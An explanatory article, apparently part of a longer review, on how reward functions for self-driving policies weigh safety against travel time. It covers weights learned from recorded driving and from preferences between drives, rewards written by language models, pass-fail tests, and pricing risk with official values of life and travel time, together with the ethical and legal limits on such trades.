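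The composite scores also contain trade-offs. Each is a plain average, so following closely counts as much as not disturbing the car behind. Each measure is scaled by its lowest and highest values, so one extreme jolt can raise every other car's jerk score. When a car had no vehicle ahead or behind, the researchers filled in the missing values from similar moments. The scores can be used to see where these cars were smooth, close to others or at risk, but not to decide which weighting a new car should use.

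### Someone still has to choose a setting

Training one policy on many weightings postpones the choice of which to use, and so far designers have usually made that choice themselves. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) draws twelve weights at random during training and then fixes a single "careful-driver" setting for use. Sisask and colleagues set all their reward weights to the maximum for testing.

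Benchmarks don't settle which weighting to use, because they score driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan ignores red lights, rewards progress strongly and penalises hard braking. A weighting that suits one benchmark may do badly on the other.

The designer also chooses the range of each weight, which limits what users can ask for. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the collision weight can be at most 3. Matching a drunk teenage driver's level of safety would take a weight of roughly 2,000, as calculated earlier, so users can't ask for even that level through the collision weight.

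## Learning the weights from drivers, preferences and language models

Designers can infer the weights from how people drive or from people's preferences between drives, instead of choosing them by hand. They can also have a language model write the reward, or set thresholds that the driving policy must meet and let the weights adjust during training.

### Weights that explain recorded driving

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good driving. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for weights under which it appears close to the best available. The maximum-entropy version assumes that drivers usually choose trajectories with a high weighted sum, but not always:

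probability of a trajectory = exp(its weighted sum) / total of exp(weighted sum) over all alternatives

Training then adjusts the weight w of each sub-reward:

new w = old w + α × (drivers' average − model's average)

where α is the step size and the averages are those of the sub-reward. If people drive more smoothly than the model predicts, the weight on smoothness rises. The fit is complete when the averages match.

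Suppose drivers can cross a junction briskly, scoring 0.9 for progress and 0.4 for smoothness, or gently, scoring 0.6 for progress and 0.9 for smoothness. In the recordings, 70% cross gently.

- With both weights at 1, the weighted sums are 1.3 and 1.5, so the model predicts that 55% cross gently.
- The model's averages are 0.735 for progress and 0.675 for smoothness, while the drivers' are 0.69 and 0.75.
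- With α at 1, the progress weight falls to 0.955 and the smoothness weight rises to 1.075.
- Further updates lead to weights of about 0.43 and 1.95, which predict the correct 70%.

Weights of 3 and 3.5 also predict 70%, but they trade progress against smoothness differently. If driving faster gained 0.3 in progress and lost only 0.2 in smoothness, the weights of 0.43 and 1.95 would favour the gentler option, while the weights of 3 and 3.5 would favour the faster one. Recordings from more varied situations narrow the range of possible weights but don't entirely remove the ambiguity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can have the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all driving equally good.

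The weight on collisions is especially uncertain because recorded drives contain almost none. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DriveCritic* that the human drives in NAVSIM average 1.00 out of 1 for avoiding collisions, to two decimal places. If the data contain no crashes, each update raises the collision penalty as long as the model gives crashes any probability. The penalty doesn't settle on its own, so its final value depends on when training stops or on an added term that discourages large weights.

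For example, suppose one second saved is worth 1 point and a driver could save one second by crashing. The model predicts that the driver would crash about once in 8,000 such choices if the collision penalty is 10, and about six times in a billion if it is 20. Both penalties fit a thousand crash-free choices well, even though they make a crash no worse than 20 seconds of delay. Choices between small risks would reveal more about how drivers weigh safety against time, but the designer would need accurate estimates of those risks, and the drivers may have misjudged them.

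*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies the method to small vehicles that travel in pairs. At each recorded instant, the planner generated candidate paths, and the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counted as the driver's choice. The log-likelihood was −3.346 for the fitted weights, −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for random choice. Equal weights therefore achieved about 70% of the fitted weights' improvement in log-likelihood over random choice. If the log-likelihoods are averages per choice, the typical probability given to the driver's choice was 3.5% with fitted weights, 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% with random choice.

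The designers then changed several of the fitted weights. The fit was based on single instants, so it did not account for problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

Fitting fewer numbers reduces the ambiguity. *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts how other cars will move, fits one angle per vehicle. This angle, called the social value orientation, describes how the driver balances other people's interests against their own. The designers still have to set the rest of the reward by hand.

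### Weights from choices between two drives

People can also compare two simulated drives, including crashes that would be rare in recordings. The standard model, as Muslimani and colleagues describe it, assumes that people tend to prefer the drive with the higher return G:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

When two options have equal returns, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 points has an 88% probability. Training sets the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

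Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected 40,560 such choices. They showed 65 people with driving experience in North America pairs of videos from a simulator and asked which drive was more reasonable. The 1,682 pairs covered 92 traffic scenarios. For each drive, they measured how badly it broke each of 14 rules on matters such as collisions, clearance, speed and lane keeping. They tested how well different models predicted the crowd's overall verdict on scenarios left out of training.

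| Model | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weighted sum | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Experts' priority order, plus a decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |

The experts wrote their priority order, a rulebook, without seeing the data. The decision tree ranked the 118 pairs that the rulebook left unranked. The rulebook did about as well as the fitted weights, and the median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice only 84.1% of the time. All three models were much less accurate on the pairs that people disagreed about, where the weighted sum was barely more accurate than chance.

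The weighted sum and the random forest had good average accuracy, but both made a serious error on a pair that compared hitting a pedestrian with hitting another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but both models ranked hitting the pedestrian higher. About 14% of all pairs involved a collision, so a complete lack of crashes in the data can't explain the error. Helou and colleagues could have given the collision pairs more influence in training, but then they would have been choosing how much collisions matter.

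The rulebook avoids this error because it puts pedestrians first, but it makes others. In another pair, one drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked it lower because driving on the correct side had priority.

The videos also limit what the weights can cover. Helou and colleagues point out that annotators can't easily judge speed or comfort from a simulation, and that the images didn't always show whether a collision had occurred. The scenarios contained no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

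*ScenicRules* (2026) reused these data and found that a separate priority order for each scenario matched people's choices better than one order for all. In one scenario, the best order ranked behaviour that others can easily interpret above extra clearance. *ScenicRules* concludes that preferences depend on context, which is plausible, but with only about 18 pairs per scenario, an order tuned to a single scenario may partly fit noise.

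### Mistaken labels and a single judge

Annotators sometimes mislabel pairs of drives, and the usual training loss gives some of these mistakes a lot of influence. If the model scores drive A 10 points above drive B but the label favours B, that pair adds about 10 to the loss, compared with 0.7 for a pair it scores equally. Muslimani and colleagues use a loss that can't exceed 2 for any pair, and prove that, under certain conditions, mislabelled pairs don't change the best solution. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, rewards trained with this loss produced more distinct driving styles than rewards trained with the usual one. The cap may be a drawback for road driving, because it also limits the influence of a rare but correct label about a crash when the model ranks that pair badly wrong.

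Song and colleagues tested whether EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, agrees with human judgement. They looked for scenes where human drivers scored poorly on progress or lane keeping, and paired each human trajectory with an alternative. EPDMS matched the human verdict in 41.4% of 1,166 test pairs, worse than guessing. The researchers chose pairs where they expected disagreement, so this result doesn't mean that EPDMS is usually wrong. A vision-language model that they trained on similar pairs reached 76.0% agreement.

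That result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the human trajectory would have scored 78.2%. The judge, one of the researchers, preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The training labels also favoured the human trajectory in every pair that traded lane keeping against progress. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise human driving. Its choice also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

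Yang and colleagues describe many planners that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one, so there are no reward weights to inspect. The pairs often don't come from people. DriveDPO, for instance, creates them by combining similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so the designers' rule for combining the two sets the trade-off.

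### DriveReward: a learned score against the rule-based one

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to score trajectories from a single front-camera image. For the training labels, a simulator calculated the sub-scores of PDMS, a rule checked whether the trajectory followed the navigation command, and a larger vision-language model judged whether it was legal. The small model therefore didn't learn from human choices either. The legality score was 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for obeying both rules, so this part of the trade-off was also set by hand.

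The advantage is that DriveReward can score scenes for which nobody has recorded the exact positions of other road users. Chen and colleagues used it to refine an imitation-trained planner and tested the result on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA:

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
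| PDMS calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned score achieved about three-quarters of the rule-based score's improvement, even though DriveReward had not been trained on CARLA scenes. Adding DriveReward's scores for commands and legality to the rules worked best. But as the driving score rose, comfort fell to about a quarter of its original level. Almost every trajectory in the DriveReward data had a perfect comfort score, so the reward may have done little to encourage smooth driving.

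Errors in a learned score can also shift the trade-off. On NAVSIM test scenes, DriveReward was right about collisions 80.6% of the time, and its progress estimates were off by 0.23 on average. A progress error of that size changes PDMS by about 0.1, nearly as much as the difference between the fast and slow plans in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues also had DriveReward choose among four trajectories from another planner. Always choosing the best one would have raised PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward's choices raised it only to 90.5. The progress score rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while the collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0 and the TTC score from 95.2 to 94.1.

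### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can write the whole reward function, including its weights. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, tried this in highway-env, mostly with Claude 3 Haiku:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the original reward, and writes several reward functions.
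2. A deep Q-network trains on each one for 20,000 steps.
3. The language model receives the best reward function and a description of its results, such as the collision rate, and writes new versions.
4. The process repeats until a reward does well enough or the rounds run out.

After five rounds, the generated reward outperformed the one written by the simulator's designers, even though the learning algorithm had been tuned for the designers' reward. The success rate was 22% higher on average across three traffic settings, with 100 scenarios each.

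Success, however, meant only avoiding a collision for 40 decisions. An agent can improve on that measure by driving more slowly, and one revised reward that Han and colleagues print would encourage this. It gives the full reward for any speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, whereas the original reward increases with speed. Han and colleagues' two measures, the success rate and the number of steps without a collision, would not show the lost time.

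The same revision changed how the reward settles conflicts. The earlier version used the lowest of three terms, for collisions, speed and lane position, so a crash reduced the reward for that step to zero. The new version was

reward = 0.6 × collision term + 0.2 × speed term + 0.2 × lane term

and a car that crashes at a good speed in the right-hand lane still earns 0.4 for that step. The language model had replaced something close to a gate with a weighted sum, and its choice of weights came without any measurement of what people want.

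Later systems give the language model more detailed feedback. In *LearningFlow* (2025), one language model analyses the driving task before another writes the reward, and revisions draw on results for each sub-reward as well as the success rate. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) designs rewards for coordinating groups of vehicles, alternating between small edits and entirely new ideas. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for mobile robots, gives the language model several raw measurements for each reward instead of a ranking, so it can correct specific weaknesses but must also decide which matters most.

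That decision can go wrong in either direction. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), GPT-5.2 used summaries of an agent's drives to revise the reward for steering through bends in CARLA. The first revision improved some measures of steering but reduced progress, and further revisions had to adjust the penalties. This is the trial-and-error tuning described earlier, done by a language model, so it can overfit in the same way.

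Human feedback can guide the search instead. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, which tests generated reward functions on a small set of human-annotated drives and keeps the best ones. A second version labels its own drives, which removes the need for annotators but can reinforce the system's biases.

### Pass marks in place of weights

Drivers don't usually minimise travel time at any cost. They want to arrive within a reasonable time while driving safely, comfortably and legally. Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, build a training method on this idea. The designer writes pass-fail tests that define success, and indicative tests that return a number to guide learning. Training compares two attempts as follows:

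1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the attempt that passes more of these tests wins.
3. If the numbers are equal, the tests are compared one by one, starting with the one that attempts have failed most often.
4. If the attempts still tie, the indicative tests decide, starting with those on which the agent has made least progress.

These judgments replace human choices in the logistic formula. One network learns a return consistent with them, and a second divides that return among the steps. The agent then trains on the resulting per-step rewards.

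Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not cars. In one task, a two-legged robot has to run fast with its torso upright and high enough off the ground. The benchmark's own reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, but the agent trained on it still ran too low, though upright. The test-driven agent met the pass marks for both and ran just as fast, although its movements were less steady. With SAC, the method matched or beat the handcrafted rewards across the tasks shown, but with PPO it fell well short on some.

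The comparison procedure would need changes to suit driving. Suppose the pass-fail tests are avoiding collisions, arriving within a minute and braking gently. A drive that scrapes a parked car but is punctual and smooth passes two tests, while a drive that hits nothing but is late and brakes hard passes only one, so the procedure prefers the drive with the collision. When two drives pass the same number of tests, the procedure first compares them on the tests that attempts fail most often, so the collision test has the least influence once collisions are rare. A designer could make the procedure always check collisions first, but that would bring back a priority order.

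Choosing the pass marks also involves trade-offs. Reducing the time limit from 60 to 50 seconds requires bolder driving. If two drives pass every test, the method gives no extra credit to the safer one. A test of a single drive also can't show whether the collision risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Judging a learned reward without knowing the right one

Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without knowing the true objective. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as agreement with a crowd, success rates and driving scores, each with its own trade-off.

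Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned rewards as a partial evaluation. The printed highway reward is simple enough to try. Suppose a drive lasts 40 steps in the right-hand lane and a crash at the twentieth step ends it. Before discounting, a safe drive at 25 metres per second scores 40, standing still scores 32 and the crash scores 19.4. The reward passes the preference test, since standing still beats crashing. But driving and standing still score the same when

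32 = 40p + 19.4 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.61. Driving therefore scores higher than standing still even if more than a third of drives end in a crash. A designer can reject this reward without knowing the right trade-off, but the check offers no way to choose between two learned rewards that both demand a reasonable level of safety and differ in how much time they give up for it.

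## Pricing risk against time, and who decides

Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, and some put a price on both risk and time. Knox and colleagues suggest doing the same in driving rewards. Each sub-reward would be an amount of money, and a drive's return would be the expected change in net profit across everyone it affects. Designers could then add the sub-rewards without choosing weights, because all of them would be in the same currency. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained this way, although designers had already used money as the reward in stock trading and tax collection.

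### How much risk a minute is worth

The price of a death comes from the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the US Department of Transportation's (USDOT) value in 2024 dollars. USDOT updates its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) yearly. The guidance now gives $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, up from the $11.6 million for 2020 that Knox and colleagues cite.

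USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a 2026 presentation for applicants for road and freight grants, uses the $13.7 million together with $21.80 for an hour of one person's travel time. These two prices give an exchange rate:

- One expected death equals 13,700,000 / 21.80, or about 628,000 hours of travel time. That is roughly 72 years.
- One minute saved for one person is worth 36 cents. It justifies an added risk of death of 0.363 / 13,700,000, or about 1 in 38 million.

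Most crashes kill nobody, so a reward also needs prices for lesser harm. USDOT (2024) lists these in 2023 dollars, with an hour of travel at $21.10:

| Crash | Price | Equivalent travel time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | $9,500 | 450 hours |
| Injury | $329,500 | 15,600 hours |
| Fatal | $14.8 million | 702,000 hours |

Published rewards are far from these rates. Isele and colleagues' reward treats a collision as equal to 220 seconds of delay, while here even a crash without injuries is equal to about 7,400 times that delay. At these prices, the cautious junction policy is also clearly better than the brisk one. It takes four seconds longer per crossing, which costs a lone passenger 2.3 cents, but it prevents eight collisions per 10,000 crossings, which is worth at least $7.60 per crossing. It would still be better if time were 300 times as expensive.

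Other outcomes are much harder to price. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours in court and even prison time, with no obvious conversion between them. Late braking may frighten passengers even if the car was never in danger. Surveys would measure this fear poorly, and whether passengers use the service again might be a better measure.

The reward for progress is also difficult to set. Suppose one ride service drops every passenger halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A fixed reward per metre values the two equally, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The right reward depends on what the passenger would do at the place where the car stops.

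### A truck trained on its operating costs

Before giving their truck adjustable reward weights, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani tried a single reward in euros, in *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning* (2026). The agent drove a simulated electric truck 2.2 km along a highway with 15 cars and, as in the later study, conventional controllers carried out its choices. With a simple reward for speed and safety, this division of work had reduced the share of trips ending in a collision or off the road from 29.4% to 1.6%.

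The new reward used the truck's total cost of operation:

- Electricity costs €0.50 per kilowatt-hour.
- The driver costs €50 per hour, or 1.4 cents per second.
- A collision, a near-collision or leaving the road costs €1,000. This is the excess, the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays.
- Arriving earns €2.78, the cost of an ideal trip plus 20% profit.

An ideal trip takes 100 seconds and costs €0.93 for electricity and €1.39 for the driver, so it makes a profit of 46 cents. One collision wipes out the profit from more than 2,000 such trips. Pathare and colleagues expected that the agent might therefore avoid danger by barely moving. They reduced the three €1,000 penalties to a tenth, added a 10-cent penalty for changing lanes and tried several weights on the payment for arriving:

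| Weight on arriving | Arrived | Collided or left the road | Average speed | Energy and driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.75 m/s | €6.87 |
| 5 | 13.6% | 2.8% | 2.78 m/s | €6.60 |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% | 11.16 m/s | €4.78 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 18.36 m/s | €3.74 |

The last agent is clearly the best of the four. Its trips cost slightly less than the €3.85 for a truck controlled by the simulator's standard driver models. But its reward is no longer in real euros. With the final weights, a collision cancels the income from fewer than two deliveries, compared with 360 at the original prices.

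The crash rate at which driving and standing still score equally moved just as far. Suppose crashes happen halfway through the trip, the alternative is standing still for 500 seconds, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per second. At the original prices, driving scores higher only if fewer than about 1 trip in 650 ends in a crash. With the penalties cut to a tenth, the limit is about 1 in 65, close to the crash rate the agent had achieved with the simple reward, which may be why the agent crawled. With a weight of 20 on arriving, the limit is 1 in 4, and the trained truck crashed far less often than that.

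Pathare and colleagues also tried to avoid using weights. In one variant, they divided each second's driver and energy costs by the distance covered in that second. In another, they used a curriculum, which starts training with an easier task. The agent first learned from safety penalties and driver cost, then also from energy cost, and finally from the payment for arriving.

| Reward | Training | Arrived | Collided or left the road | Ran out of time |
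|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prices | All at once | 2.50% | 6.20% | 91.30% |
| Real prices | Curriculum | 7.15% | 9.60% | 83.25% |
| Divided by distance | All at once | 73.25% | 3.50% | 23.25% |
| Divided by distance | Curriculum | 73.50% | 2.90% | 23.60% |

The curriculum made little difference. At real prices, the share of trips that arrived fell from 45% to 10% when the energy cost was added, because driving slowly saves electricity. Dividing by distance worked much better, but it is effectively a way of weighting the reward terms. Driving at 2 metres per second for 500 seconds costs five times as much in driver's pay as an ideal trip, and the division raises this to 55 times.

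These failures are stronger evidence of a problem with the training than with the prices. At real prices, a truck that always arrived safely would earn 46 cents per trip, while one that stood still would lose about €6.90. The prices favoured driving, but the agent didn't learn to do it. *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026) describes the later move to separate rewards for safety, time and energy as a way to represent the trade-offs explicitly.

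The price of time may also need rethinking, because a self-driving truck may have no driver to pay. Time then matters because of the cargo and the vehicle. Even for ordinary trucks, driver's pay is an incomplete measure. UK guidance has long used it to value faster freight journeys, but *Forthcoming change updates to road freight values of travel time* describes a revision that draws on new evidence and is due to become definitive in May 2026.

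### Whose costs count

The truck's €1,000 collision penalty is the cost to the owner, and equals 20 hours of the driver's pay. USDOT values the average injury crash at more than 9,000 hours of a truck driver's time, a figure that includes costs to the people the truck hits. An operator that trains its trucks only on its own costs will therefore accept far more risk than Knox and colleagues' proposal to count everyone's profit and loss would allow.

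Leaving other road users out of the trade-off can also shift risk onto them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that their risk generally differs from the automated car's, and warns that trading only the car's safety against efficiency could disregard theirs. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) says this may leave weaker road users with higher risks. Its planner aims to distribute risk fairly instead.

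Counting everyone's harm at the same price removes this incentive, but the result may still be unfair. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist at three distances, with these expected deaths per billion passes:

| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Far | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The car passes close if the reward covers only the passenger's risk, and takes the middle position if it covers the total risk. Under a rule that keeps the highest individual risk as low as possible, the car takes the far position. This causes one more expected death per billion passes, so someone who cares only about the number of deaths would reject it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that companies should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce total harm.

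A related objection to the prices themselves is that what people would pay to reduce their own small risks may be a poor guide to the risks they should be allowed to impose on others. A passenger chooses the trip and gets the time it saves, whereas the cyclist did not agree to the risk and gains nothing from it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) says a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent.

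Monetary totals can reflect this distinction. If the cyclist's risk counts three times as much as the passenger's, the weighted totals are 28, 17 and 16, and the car takes the far position. But somebody has to choose the factor of three, and converting everything to money was meant to avoid choosing weights.

USDOT's own method has a similar gap. In its 2024 guidance, USDOT acknowledges that a project with positive net benefits can leave some people worse off and encourages applicants to report who gains and who loses, but it recommends no method for weighting the gains and losses of different income groups. Its nationwide averages do prevent one unfairness by counting a life or an hour the same in poor and rich districts. A ride service that used each customer's own willingness to pay would drive more boldly for wealthy passengers, and pedestrians would bear part of the risk.

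Prices for small risks are also a poor guide to near-certain death. Hardly anyone would accept $13.7 million to be killed, so the figure can't determine what a car should do when it is bound to hit somebody. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. A reward based on total cost would permit the swerve whenever it lowered the expected harm.

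Lawlor's rule is for emergencies and would be hard to extend to ordinary driving. Moving out to give a cyclist more room slightly raises the risk for oncoming traffic, so a strict version of the rule would forbid it. A version that ignored very small risks would need a threshold, and choosing that threshold raises the same problem as choosing the tolerances in a priority order.

Philosophers disagree about how much emergencies of this kind can teach about everyday driving. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* considers them useful for testing ethical theories but calls for more attention to routine risks, while Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments that such cases are largely irrelevant. The two positions are closer than they look, because small routine risks add up to deaths across a fleet. If a manoeuvre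 carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian and a fleet performs it a million times, its designers should expect about one death.

### Trades that the law rules out

Suppose a car with one passenger waits 30 seconds at a red light. At USDOT's prices that time is worth 18 cents, which justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 75 million. On an empty road at night, the risk of driving on may well be lower, so a reward made up only of time and harm would favour running the light.

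Adding the expected fine to the reward doesn't reliably stop the car from breaking traffic rules. If the fine is $200 and the police catch one offence in 10,000, the expected penalty is 2 cents. Running a red light is illegal even when the time saved is worth more than that. A designer can instead put traffic rules in a gate or at the top of a priority order, and use monetary values to weigh the remaining choices.

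Some laws also limit how a car may weigh harm to different people. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued 20 guidelines, one of which forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. Germany included a similar ban in its 2021 law on autonomous driving. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) takes the commission's guidelines as a starting point for an ethics of risk.

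The monetary values a government assigns to lives could easily conflict with that ban. In 2024, the US product-safety agency valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. A car trained on a reward that used those values would have steered towards adults to spare children, and the reward would have had to be revised when the policy was withdrawn.

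### One crossing, several interests

Knox and colleagues list the parties with a stake in the reward, including passengers, ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, people in other cars, residents, research funders and society at large. These parties can disagree even about a routine manoeuvre. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford recalls lab meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, and considers such cases harder than the famous dilemmas.

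Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk without lights where a pedestrian is waiting. If the car yields, its passengers lose six seconds, and if it drives on, the pedestrian loses six seconds. In 2023 dollars, USDOT values an hour in a car at $21.10 but an hour of walking or waiting at $38.80.

- With one passenger, yielding costs 3.5 cents and driving on costs the pedestrian 6.5 cents. The total favours yielding, even before counting any risk.
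- With four passengers, yielding costs 14 cents. The total now favours driving on, provided this adds less than about a 1 in 170 million risk of killing the pedestrian.
- A ride company that counts only its customers' time prefers driving on in both cases, unless the risk of a crash is high enough to matter to the company.
- The pedestrian prefers the car to yield in both cases. So does a law that gives pedestrians priority, however many people are in the car.

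Passengers may be less selfish than the ride company assumes in its reward. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* reports a representative survey in Germany in which people chose manoeuvres for automated cars in pictures of everyday traffic. Their choices differed significantly from pure collision avoidance, and they were willing to take some risk for the benefit of others. But their choices in the survey had no consequences for them, so the same people might still prefer a faster service when they are late.

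### Prices that vary with the place and the trip

USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values travel time as a percentage of hourly income that varies with purpose, mode and distance. In 2023 dollars, an hour of local business travel is worth $33.50 and an hour of personal travel $19.40. A car that applied these values would accept 73% more risk per minute saved on a business trip than on a personal one.

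Urgency varies even more. Knox and colleagues mention two passengers going to a drug store, one for urgently needed medication and the other for a snack, and suggest that passengers could choose to share how important their trip is. But if declaring an emergency made the car faster, many passengers would have a reason to declare one, and people outside the car would share the added risk.

Regional differences are smaller, at least within the United States. Caltrans, California's transport department, compares the federal $21.80 an hour with its own $16.45 in 2021 dollars, or roughly $19 in 2024 dollars. *Value of Delay Time and Road User Costs* (Milligan and Pike, 2025) gives $38.97 per car for delays at road works in Texas, which is about $26 per person at the national average of 1.52 people per car. The highest of these prices is less than 1.5 times the lowest. The truck study and USDOT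 differ by a factor of more than 400 on how much driver's time a crash is worth, so whose harm counts matters much more than the exact price of an hour.

Driving customs may differ more between regions than the value placed on time does. Knox and colleagues suggest that an ideal design might need a separate reward function for each region, or one that takes the region and the people affected as inputs. A policy conditioned on the reward weights could then drive differently in each region.

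### Who sets the prices

Official prices are political decisions as well as measurements. In 2024, USDOT recommended counting a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 as $250 of damage. In May 2025, following an executive order, it stopped recommending any price for carbon dioxide. A driving reward tied to these prices would have stopped penalising emissions, although their effect on the climate had not changed. USDOT wrote its guidance for public investments and regulations, and it does not cover how car makers should write a reward.

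Some companies have published parts of their approach to this trade-off, including Mobileye's RSS formula and nuTonomy's rulebooks. Two of the three researchers on the truck study work for Volvo Group, and the study gives every price and weight. These are all research publications, so they don't show how any vehicle that a company sells or operates makes the trade-off.

If a company and a regulator proposed different trade-offs between risk and time, they would have no standard test for choosing between them. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward function serves the interests of the people it affects. When the reward function is tuned by trial and error, whoever is watching the agent drive decides the trade-off.
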